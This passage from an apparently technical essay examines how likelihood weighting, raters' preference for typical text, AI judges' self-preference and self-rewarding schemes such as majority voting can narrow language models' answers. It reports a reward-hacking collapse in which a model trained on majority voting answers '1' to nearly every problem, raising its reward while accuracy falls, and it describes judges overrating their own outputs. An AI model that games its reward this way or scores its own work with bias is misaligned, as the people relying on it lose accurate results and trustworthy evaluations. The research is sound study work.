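| Common answer | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
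| Middle answer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Rare answer | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of answers | 2.45 | 1.81 | 1.15 | 3.00 |

Here β does affect ties. If a developer cuts β to a quarter of its value while the raters' bias stays the same, the result can move from the α = β column to the α = 4β column. A weaker penalty therefore increases the effect of the raters' preference for typical responses.

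In the last column, a penalty on likelihood exactly cancels the prior, so the three answers become equally common. This penalty is risky as a remedy because the prior also keeps the model from writing nonsense. The mode-anchored rewards of GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this risk by applying the correction only to answers above a quality threshold.

The formula may overstate how much sharpening to expect. It uses the likelihood of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from likelihoods averaged per token. If raters respond to the average, and all the answers have n tokens, the exponent γ is only 1 + α/(βn), a correction that the paper does not make. With 100-token answers and α equal to β, γ would be 1.01 instead of 2. It would reach 2 only if β were a hundredth of α. A positive α is therefore good evidence that sharpening will occur, but it is weak evidence of how much.

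### Why weighting pairs may change nothing

WPO does not add likelihood to the reward. It multiplies each pair's loss by the likelihoods of the two answers, and there is a strong argument that this has no effect on the final policy. Suppose that 60 raters in 100 prefer the gap year joke to the mugging joke. If every vote counts for only a tenth, the totals are 6 and 4, and the gap year joke still has 60% of the support. In terms of the loss, let q be the chance that the model assigns to a win for the gap year joke. The weighted loss is

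w · [−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)]

and it is lowest at q = 0.6 for every positive weight w.

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a general version of this in Theorem 2. Any positive weight leaves the optimum unchanged if it doesn't depend on which answer won. The weight may depend on the current policy, as long as each training step treats it as a constant. WPO's weights meet these requirements.

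The theorem covers only the paper's own preference loss, without a KL penalty. Extending it to DPO takes one more step, which the paper does not include. DPO's loss for a pair is also lowest when the model's predicted chance of a win matches the actual share of votes. If the model can match the votes on every pair at once, it minimizes the loss on each pair, so the optimum is π* with or without WPO's weights.

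This is the best mathematical reason to doubt that likelihood weighting makes models conventional. It depends on four conditions, though:

- The Bradley-Terry model holds, so that one score per answer explains all the votes.
- The data has full support, meaning that every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in it.
- The amount of data is unlimited.
- The model is tabular, which means that it can set the probability of each answer independently of all the others.

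#### If one score per answer is not enough

A single score per answer cannot describe preferences that run in a circle. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that averaging the votes of raters who disagree can produce such circles, even if each rater is consistent. Suppose that raters prefer the mugging joke to the espresso pun, the pun to the gap year joke, and the gap year joke to the mugging joke, each by two votes to one. With equal weights, the best fit gives all three the same reward.

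The result changes if the jokes have prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and each pair is weighted by the product of its two probabilities. The fitted reward of the pun is then 0.48 below that of the mugging joke, while the gap year joke's is 0.07 above it, so the weighting benefits the rarest joke. If the cycle of preferences ran the other way, the signs would be reversed. When the Bradley-Terry model fails, likelihood weighting can therefore distort preferences without consistently favouring the conventional answer.

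#### If answers are missing or data is scarce

Full support matters because weighting can't recover information from a comparison that never took place. A filter creates the same problem by giving some pairs a weight of zero. Removing a pair regardless of the winner does little harm if other comparisons still connect its answers, because the difference in reward between A and C follows from the differences between A and B and between B and C. But if the filter removes every comparison that involves the gap year joke, the remaining votes provide no information about its reward.

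When data and training steps are limited, the weights affect how fast the model learns. With the per-token weights from the earlier WPO example, a vote between two rare jokes at first moves the implicit rewards about a sixth as much as a vote between two common ones. If training stops early, the model will have learned less about which rare jokes are good. This preserves the prior more than it sharpens it, because the weights reduce the effects of praise and criticism of rare jokes equally.

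#### If answers share parameters

The tabular condition is the least realistic. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so making one answer more probable also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest fit the model can represent, and that pairs appearing more often in the data have more influence on this fit. Multiplying a pair's loss by a weight is equivalent to changing how often the pair appears, so likelihood weights can change the optimum when the tabular condition fails.

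In one example, three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable. If most of the data compares the first answer with the third, DPO raises the number because the first answer usually wins. This lowers the probability of the second answer, which is the best of the three, and the average reward can fall below its starting value even with unlimited data and no labelling mistakes.

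A variation shows how likelihood weights could cause the same failure. Suppose the first answer is the mugging joke, with a prior probability of 4/9, the second is the gap year joke, with 1/9, and the third is the espresso pun, with 4/9. The data contains every pair equally often, and β is 0.1. Unweighted DPO works well here, raising the probability of the gap year joke from 11% to about 95%.

If each pair is now weighted by the product of its answers' current probabilities, the comparison between the two common jokes initially counts four times as much as either of the others. That is just enough to turn training in the wrong direction. The mugging joke becomes more probable and the gap year joke less so, which further reduces the weight of the comparisons that favour the gap year joke. Training ends with the mugging joke above 99.9% probability, so the policy has reinforced its own starting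 point even though the weights never depended on which joke won.

This example shows that a reversal is possible, but it does not predict that one will occur in real models. Real models have billions of parameters, and WPO averages its weights per token. For jokes of 20 tokens, a fourfold difference in probability becomes a difference of about 7% in weight, which is too small to cause the reversal here.

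### Whether WPO corrects for the right thing

If a model cannot fit every pair, there is a good reason to concentrate on the answers it actually gives. Statisticians do this with importance weighting, which makes data from one source stand in for data from another. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to reward models, which become less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers they were trained on. If μ is the model that wrote the answers in the dataset, the correct weight for a pair is

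[π(A) · π(B)] / [μ(A) · μ(B)]

An answer's weight is the policy's probability of giving it divided by the probability under the model that generated the dataset, so an answer counts for more if the policy is more likely to give it than that model was. WPO uses only the numerator. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if the model that generated the dataset was equally likely to give any answer, which is not true of real language models.

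Leaving out the denominator of the weight counts probability twice. If the policy itself generated the dataset, the correct weight is 1 for every pair. Suppose three jokes have prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pair of the two most common jokes already appears six times as often as the pair of the two rarest. Weighting each pair by the product of its probabilities multiplies this by six again, so the common pair has 36 times the influence of the rare one. WPO's per-token averaging reduces the excess but does not remove it.

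Still, Ackermann and colleagues call WPO's weight a reasonable heuristic and found that it consistently improved on DPO in their experiments. They also accept that assuming a uniform author may be sensible when μ is unknown, which can easily happen with mixed datasets such as UltraFeedback. The critique undermines the claim that WPO reproduces training on the model's own answers, but it does not show that the weighting is harmful.

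*Soft Preference Optimization* gives a different reason for such weights. It suggests reducing the influence of pairs in which both answers are poor, and gives low probability as an example of poor quality. But an original answer can have low probability and still be good.

### When the weight depends on the winner

The invariance theorem does not apply to methods that treat votes differently according to which answer won. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer the rare joke, and that a filter drops half of their votes because the model gave them low probability. Out of 100 votes, 30 remain for the rare joke and 40 for the common one, so the apparent support for the rare joke falls from 60% to 43%. Collecting more data would not correct this. If the method reversed those labels instead of dropping them, support would fall to 30%.

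The optimal policy magnifies this error. Halving the votes for the rare joke halves its odds, and the policy raises that factor to the power 1/β. When β is 0.1, the rare joke becomes about a thousand times less probable, relative to the common one, than it would have been without the filter.

The same filter can also correct a mistake. Suppose that only 20% of raters prefer the rare joke, but a fifth of all labels are flipped by accident. The rare joke then appears to have 32% support, and dropping half of its votes brings that to 19%, close to the true 20%. Careless raters and divided raters can produce the same vote totals, so the totals alone are not enough to tell whether the filter is removing accidents or a real taste.

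#### The link to the sharpening exponent

Weighting by the winner's likelihood turns out to be the same thing as a likelihood bonus. The derivation is short, though neither Zhang and colleagues nor the WPO paper gives it. Let each vote count in proportion to π_ref(winner)^α. Votes for A then gain or lose relative to votes for B by a factor of [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)]^α, so the reward gap that the model learns is

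r(A) − r(B) + α log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)]

Adding α log π_ref to the reward produces exactly this gap, and the sharpening exponent is again 1 + α/β. Weighting by the loser's likelihood reverses the sign of α and gives 1 − α/β, which favours rare answers. Multiplying the two weights, as WPO does, cancels the effect, in agreement with the theorem.

If the weights come from the current policy instead of the fixed reference model, an answer that becomes more probable gives more weight to the preferences that favor it, which makes it more probable again. Solving for the equilibrium gives an exponent of β/(β − α). When α is half of β, the exponent is 2, compared with 1.5 for fixed weights. When α is at least β, there is no stable equilibrium, and among equally good answers any initial lead grows until one of them has nearly all the probability.

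Averaging the weights per token makes α equal to 1/n for an answer of n tokens. With β at 0.1, answers of 100 tokens would have an exponent of 1.11, but those of 10 tokens or fewer would be unstable. With β at 0.01, answers of up to 100 tokens would be unstable. Such a feedback loop might explain why weighting by the winner alone did worse than plain DPO in most of Zhou and colleagues' tests, though win rates cannot confirm it.

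### Preference collapse and its remedy

A model's answers may not reflect the votes even when the votes are counted fairly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that for questions of taste or opinion, a model should give each answer in proportion to its support. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a model that maximises reward without any penalty gives the first answer every time. With the KL penalty and β at 1, the model's odds of giving the first answer are its prior odds multiplied by the odds in the votes. These odds match the votes only if the prior odds are even.

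If the reference model favours the first of two answers by 99 to 1 and 70% of raters prefer the second, the trained model still gives the second only 2.3% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the prior is so lopsided that the minority view practically disappears. This happens even with a perfect reward model, and replacing the KL penalty with related measures of divergence does not prevent it.

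The researchers found that lopsided priors are common. When they drew two random answers to a prompt from Llama-2-7B or the smaller OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences between the same answers were more even. But as the researchers suggest, differences in the answers' length may explain much of this.

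Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability out:

maximise E[r(y) − log π(y)]

The optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)), so the prior disappears and the answers match the votes. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only such penalty that makes them match, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The earlier reward formula gives the same optimum when β is 1 and α is −1, the case in which three equally good answers became equally common.

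The danger mentioned there appeared when OPT-1.3B began to write unnatural text. Its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model trained on sensible answers cannot be relied on to give them all low scores.

Xiao and colleagues therefore developed a conditional version. It matches preferences among answers whose reference probability is above a threshold and keeps a KL penalty for the rest. Reference probability then helps determine what counts as natural language but no longer affects the ranking of answers above the threshold. A measure of the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT (41%).

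However, a model can reproduce the balance of preferences between given pairs of answers more faithfully and still write more predictable answers. In the Llama experiment, the reported entropy was 0.79 with the conditional method and 1.05 with standard RLHF, while the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

### The best case for trusting the prior

The prior contains a great deal of knowledge as well as bias, so sharpening can improve a model on tasks with one right answer. Huang and colleagues found that the model Phi-3.5-Mini's correct solutions to competition mathematics problems tended to have noticeably higher likelihoods than its incorrect ones. Across a range of models and tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat building an answer from the most likely token at each step.

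Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why a model's own expectations can stand in for labels. They imagine a large set of questions, of which only N have labelled answers. Very many complete sets of answers agree with the labels, and most of them are wrong about the other questions. The standard defence is to prefer sets with a short description, by maximising

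accuracy on the labels − √( (2 · bits + c) / (2N) )

"Bits" here is the length of the description, and c is a constant that depends on the desired confidence in the result. The length comes from a prior, under which a set of answers with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to describe. Qiu and colleagues define coherence as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set when it predicts each answer from the ones before it. The most coherent set therefore has the shortest description. ICM maximises a quantity closely related to coherence.

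The main theorem gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy that depends on the choice of prior. The bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the process that generates the true answers. A pretrained model is the natural choice because it was trained on the largest available sample of human writing. On this argument, discounting answers that the model assigns low probability is a principled way to avoid learning chance patterns from a small set of labels.

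Coherence can favor a less popular answer to a question if that answer fits well with the others. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both their burgers and their fries, while the rest divide evenly among four other combinations. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%, but the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both.

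Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives the method the best lower bound, which does not make it the best in typical cases, and that they did not compare the method directly with other ways of preventing overfitting. The argument also supports a pretrained prior more than one that has already been through preference training. They tested how well coherence under different priors tracked the public ratings of eight chatbots. Using a larger model as the prior improved the agreement more for base models than for chat models. Eight chatbots is a small sample, but the result is a reason to avoid using the current policy to judge feedback, since preference training may already have distorted its predictions.

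Sampling for coherence raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of grade-school mathematics from 24.9% to 35.6%. Early attempts sometimes led to mode collapse, in which the model settled on coherent but poor answers. To reduce this, the researchers sampled half of the new answers using the original context instead of the latest one, a method they compare to a KL penalty.

The theory is also limited in how it applies to taste, because it measures success by how often a single answer to each question agrees with the truth. Suppose that there is no single truth, and that 60% of people favour one joke, 30% another and 10% a third. A model that always tells the first joke agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. One that tells the jokes in proportion to their support agrees only 46% of the time, so the model that has collapsed onto one joke scores higher.

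## Do human and AI raters prefer typical text?

The sharpening exponent exceeds 1 only if α is positive, and a positive α can come from the raters as well as from the training method. If raters tend to choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, their votes already contain a likelihood bonus, which even plain RLHF or DPO can pass on to the model. Researchers have looked for this bonus in votes from both people and AI judges, the language models that often replace people in labeling preference data.

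### The HelpSteer measurement

Zhang and colleagues expected a positive α because of older psychology research. They cite the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they have encountered before, and research on processing fluency, which suggests that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to read. They also cite the availability heuristic, in which things that come easily to mind seem more likely, and schema congruity theory, which predicts that people are less critical of information that fits what they already think. This research predates modern chatbots, so it is a reason to look for the bias in preference data but doesn't provide an estimate of its size.

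To get an estimate, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, computed each answer's average log-likelihood per token (ℓ) under a base model, and fitted

P(A gets the higher helpfulness rating) = σ( α · [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)] )

If likelihood made no difference, α would be close to zero. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. When two answers differ in likelihood by one standard deviation, the likelier one has about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating. In the earlier example, the mugging joke had a per-token probability of 0.5 and the gap year joke 0.2. With an α of 0.57, the mugging joke would get 63 votes in 100 even if the two were equally good.

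The estimate of α changed little when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor: it was 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

Their checks on other datasets are weaker evidence. They took 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability. Across five base models, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance would give 50%. Only two of the datasets have purely human labels. One, a collection of summaries, had the lowest rates of the four (51.6% to 56.4%), and its lowest rate is within sampling error of chance. The other, a later version of HelpSteer, had rates from 56.2% to 60.8%. These checks also did not control for correctness. A base model that assigns higher probability to true statements than to false ones would agree with careful raters even if the raters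 did not prefer typical text.

### Typicality or quality

Two equally accurate answers can differ in quality, since one may be clumsy or badly organised. A base model will probably give that answer a lower likelihood, and raters will rightly mark it down. The HelpSteer regression has no terms for fluency, coherence or length, although the dataset includes ratings of coherence and verbosity. The estimate of α therefore includes the effect of any other merit that raters value and that makes text more likely under a base model.

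Other preference data show some of these rival influences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a modest length-related bias, and slightly more joy and love in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, lists answer style, opening words and response speed among the things that may sway votes. An effect of length could easily be mistaken for an effect of typicality, because the later words of a long answer tend to be easier to predict.

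A single slope also cannot show whether raters prefer the more familiar of two good answers, as the typicality account requires. If raters rejected garbled answers but had no preference between two well-written ones, the regression would still give a positive α, because garbled answers are improbable and lose. But the votes on two good jokes would split evenly, and training would not sharpen the distribution between them. The HelpSteer analysis does not isolate pairs in which both answers are good, and a correctness rating would be little help in finding such pairs among jokes or poems.

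Creative writing is also where raters disagree most. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when agreement is near chance, the majority vote depends on which raters happened to take part. Pooling many such votes largely cancels out personal tastes, but not a preference that most raters share. Even a small typicality bias could then strongly influence what the model learns about stories and jokes.

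At least in HelpSteer, people's votes probably favour text to which base models assign high probability. It is unclear how much of this reflects a preference for familiar text, and 0.57 is better read as an upper estimate of that preference than as a measurement of it.

### AI judges and perplexity

Researchers can compare an AI judge's votes with the probabilities that the same model assigns to the answers. The idea that the two are linked came from research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, first released in 2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 dialogues in which people had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time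 when they preferred the other answer.

The researchers attributed self-preference to familiarity. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that favours unsurprising text will favour its own. To test this, they sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six open models in the main test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested later. For most judges, having written one of the answers made no significant difference. The researchers could not test the explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

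Uncertainty could also explain GPT-4's lopsided record. People preferred its answers in 88% of the pairs that had a winner, so a judge that guessed in favour of the usually better model when unsure would make most of its mistakes in GPT-4's favour. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality.

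#### Later tests of the explanation

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives perplexity a smaller role. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions, and the two answers were often in different languages. For M-Prometheus, a multilingual judge, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference was only −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. M-Prometheus also favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same. The researchers acknowledge that noise in their perplexity measurements may have made the link look weaker than it is.

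Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used coding and instruction-following tasks in which a program can check each requirement. They measured how often a judge passed a requirement that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio on the coding tasks was 20, although it made few mistakes overall.

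If perplexity explained the bias, the ratio should fall to about 1 among answers of similar perplexity. For nine open-weight judges, the ratio in the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity was 1.48 on code, 0.94 on instruction-following and 1.03 on a medical test whose reference verdicts came from a panel of models. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be reliable. Perplexity therefore does not explain the bias on code, and these judges showed little self-preference overall on the other two tests. Whether a judge recognised its own work was more informative than perplexity. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not.

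Chae and colleagues tested self-preference without asking models to judge their own prose. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences, and then all ten scored the sets without knowing who had chosen them. The models' choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the chooser 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher scores on average. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Self-preference fell to 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, and the judges rated their own sets slightly lower for originality. This is good evidence against a bias towards a model's own choice of story material, but weaker evidence about a bias towards familiar wording, because every judge saw the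 same sentences.

In a second experiment, answers labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than answers labelled as another model's selection, regardless of who had selected them. Labels had much less effect in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, but revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%.

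Some preferences for other models' text are also hard to explain by familiarity. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, AI judges strongly favoured stories by reasoning models, although most of the judges were Llama models from before reasoning models became common. The judges may have been responding to surface features such as sentence length. By contrast, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found that all twelve of their image-captioning models favoured their own captions. They suggest likelihood as the reason, but the self-preference scores alone do not test this.

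The effect of self-preference on variety depends on its cause. A judge that rewards low perplexity favours text that is typical by its own probabilities, which can raise the sharpening exponent. A judge that rewards its own habits may spread unusual ones, as the reward for goblins did. In either case, developers who use the same judge train their models towards a common target. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behave like them, so AI labels could make different models more alike even without making them more conventional.

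### When every candidate is typical

Raters can only choose among the answers they see, which developers usually sample independently from one or more models. If a model tells the gap year joke once in a hundred answers, only about 4% of its sets of four will give raters a chance to choose it. Each comparison therefore already appears in proportion to the probabilities of its answers. This is likelihood weighting without the per-token averaging that makes WPO's weighting so mild. It doesn't depend on which answer wins, so enough data could in theory make up for it, but in practice many comparisons never occur.

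Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday chatbot requests. For each request, participants chose among a default answer from Llama 3.3 and three answers that the researchers had curated. Two of the curated answers expressed opposing values, and the third balanced them. For example, a message to someone struggling with a loss might appeal to faith or offer secular comfort.

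People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, all of them leaned towards secular values over traditional ones, and towards self-expression over economic and physical security. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The main analysis left out every case where a participant chose the default Llama answer, so it shows that tastes differ, but not how often people prefer the typical answer when they have a real choice.

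The gap was just as clear in the sets of candidates. When a model produced four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one emphasised security in 30%. Choosing tokens more randomly did not reliably raise these figures. But the models could write the missing answers when prompted differently. The figures rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers asked for all four answers at once and told the models to represent diverse values.

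An audit of votes or candidates can identify a pressure on training, but not how much it changes the model. That also depends on whether the reward model learns the bias, on β, and on the other stages of training. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore also used prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, to try to teach two Llama models each of the four values in turn. GPT-4o always voted for the answer it judged closer to the target value, so the votes came from a consistent rater whose instructions did not favour typical answers.

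With independently sampled candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With candidates that one model had written to be diverse, they won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also scored the results, so these win rates show whether the models learned its preference, not whether people would like their answers. But the rater's instructions were the same in both conditions, and only the candidates differed. A model can therefore fail to learn a rater's preference even if the rater expresses it perfectly and the algorithm gives every vote its full weight.

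The researchers used the second way of collecting candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and many explained their choices in writing. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four candidates came from the request for diverse answers, and the fourth was Llama's default. This would allow a more direct test of typicality bias than HelpSteer does, because researchers could count how often people choose the default over the other three and check whether its likelihood or its quality explains the choice.

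## Training runs that reward likely or agreeing answers

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same votes, once with likelihood weighting and once without, and compare how varied the answers are. No published study appears to have done this, either for WPO or for a filter that drops surprising votes. Zhou and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues both compared WPO with DPO on performance, but not on variety. The missing comparison is the main gap in the evidence, and anyone who has the two trained models could fill it with little work by sampling repeatedly from each. For now, the best evidence comes from experiments in which some other part of the training favours likely text.

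### Keeping the likeliest half

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) ran ten rounds of training, each time fine-tuning a fresh copy of the small pretrained language model OPT-125m on text sampled from the previous round's model. One version of the experiment used only the half of the samples to which the model assigned the highest likelihood, and another used a random half.

After ten rounds, the training text in the likelihood version contained 5% as many words from outside the thousand most common as it had at the start, compared with 57% in the random version. The final model's writing had 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 in the random version. Keeping a random half of the text did no more damage than keeping all of it, so the loss came from favouring likely text, not from training on less text.

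These numbers can't simply be applied to preference training, because the chain had no raters and its ten rounds compound a loss that might be small in one. Human text also slowed the decline a great deal. In an unfiltered chain with 30% new human text in every round, 81% of the rarer words survived. In a much simpler model based on word counts, the likelihood filter did no more harm than random selection. Le attributes this difference to how sharply neural models rank whole lines.

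Le also tried the opposite filter on the word-count models, favouring rare words. This preserved 56% of those words in one corpus, compared with 20% for a random half. However, the model became worse at predicting human text because the filter also kept the errors around the rare words.

One filter for preference data had a much smaller effect. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a method that keeps a pair only if several evaluators agree on it, which left 1,871 of 54,236 pairs. The selected pairs covered 184 of 200 clusters of meaning, compared with 187 for a random selection of the same size, and the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.811, compared with 0.827. So even a very strict filter can leave the range of the data almost intact. However, this filter relied on agreement among evaluators, not on the trained model's own probabilities, and the comparison covers the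 training data, not the model's answers. A filter could also keep every topic but favor pairs in which the more familiar answer won.

### Early evidence from preference training

Two 2024 studies of preference training found a link between likelihood and output variety. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, with six settings for each method. They tracked the per-token likelihood each model gave to the preferred answers in a held-out set of pairs. Within each method, models that gave these answers lower likelihood generally used a wider range of word sequences across prompts.

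Models with slightly lower likelihood also gave better answers, as judged by a reward model. When likelihood fell too far, quality dropped while the variety of wording kept rising, because the models had begun to include irrelevant or nonsensical words. Shi and colleagues identify two warning signs of this decline. Either the entropy over the ten most likely next tokens starts to fall after an initial rise, or those ten tokens together lose probability to all other tokens. Models with higher likelihood were also better at recalling facts in answer to trivia questions.

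The researchers then added a term to DPO that directly rewards the likelihood of the preferred answer, and tried it at four strengths. Higher likelihood again went with lower variety. Where the term barely changed likelihood, it barely changed performance either. This is close to a comparison of training with and without a likelihood reward, but the term raises the likelihood of every preferred answer, including unusual ones, while likelihood weighting gives some votes more influence than others.

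*ORPO* (2024) introduced a method that includes a similar likelihood term and compared it with SFT followed by DPO. Answers to the same prompt were more alike after ORPO than after SFT and DPO. Their average cosine similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.89 rather than 0.80 for Phi-2, and 0.90 rather than 0.89 for Llama 2. Answers to different prompts were less alike after ORPO. Unlike DPO, ORPO also uses no reference model, so the likelihood term may not explain the whole difference.

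### Letting the model reward itself

Some newer methods use no raters or answer key. They reward the model only for its confidence or for agreement among its own answers, so they rely on its probabilities far more than methods that weight raters' votes.

**Majority voting** rewards solutions that agree with each other. The model solves a problem several times, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Training usually uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution's reward with the average of its group and makes the above-average solutions more probable. Voting amplifies an answer's existing lead. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and a single rival the other 40%, the first answer wins a vote among nine samples 73% of the time. If training raises its share to 70%, it wins 90% of the votes.

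**Self-certainty** rewards confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the formula as

r(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ KL(U ‖ π(next token))

where U is a distribution that gives every possible token the same probability. The reward is the average distance between U and the model's actual predictions. If there were only four possible words, a position where the model found them equally likely would score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would score 2.08. A closely related reward is the average log-likelihood of the answer, which is the bonus in the formula for the sharpening exponent with nothing else in the reward.

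He and colleagues argue that all such rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution. This helps if the model's confident answers tend to be right and fails badly if they tend to be wrong. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the model's prior than on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

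#### What the model gains

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code, instruction-following and general knowledge. The table gives the average scores.

| Reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
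| Self-certainty | 29.8% | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| Majority voting | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Outcome masking | 35.2% | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Correct answers from a key | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

On the largest model, majority voting achieved most of the gain that an answer key would have given. This somewhat overstates the method's performance, because when a model collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues reported its best version from before the collapse, and they needed correct answers to identify that version.

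#### How it collapses

Training with majority voting led the smallest model to answer "1" to almost every problem, although 1 was correct for only about 2.4% of them. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while the average reward rose from 1.35 to 1.996 out of 2 (one point was for putting the answer in the required format).

The collapse spreads from problem to problem because the same parameters produce all the answers. If "1" wins a few votes by chance, training makes it slightly more probable on every problem, and it then wins more votes. Once all the samples agree, they get the same reward, and because GRPO learns from differences in reward, the model receives no signal that would reverse the collapse. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because it applies to each token that departs from the reference model, and a final answer is only a few tokens long. Changing the answer therefore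 adds much less to the penalty than changing the reasoning.

Rewarding self-certainty failed differently, producing overconfident repetition. Starting with a better model delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with majority voting improved from 76.3% to 79.8% on the validation problems, then fell to 75.1%.

#### Hiding the answer from training

Ye and colleagues propose outcome masking as a remedy. The vote still determines the reward, but the training update skips the tokens of the final answer and changes only the reasoning that leads to it. The model can no longer increase its reward simply by making "1" more probable.

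Two further changes make the vote more reliable. Each solution's reward is the share of the group that agrees with it, so an answer given by five of eight samples gets 0.625 and one given by the other three gets 0.375, instead of 1 and 0. The model also reads its solutions in pairs and gives a short final answer after each pair, which adds 56 votes to the original eight and takes little compute.

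With masking, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 80.6% and finished at 80.3%. The number of different answers stayed close to that seen in training with an answer key. Removing the mask brought the collapse back. A partial mask helped only if it was strong. Training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, degraded slowly at half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

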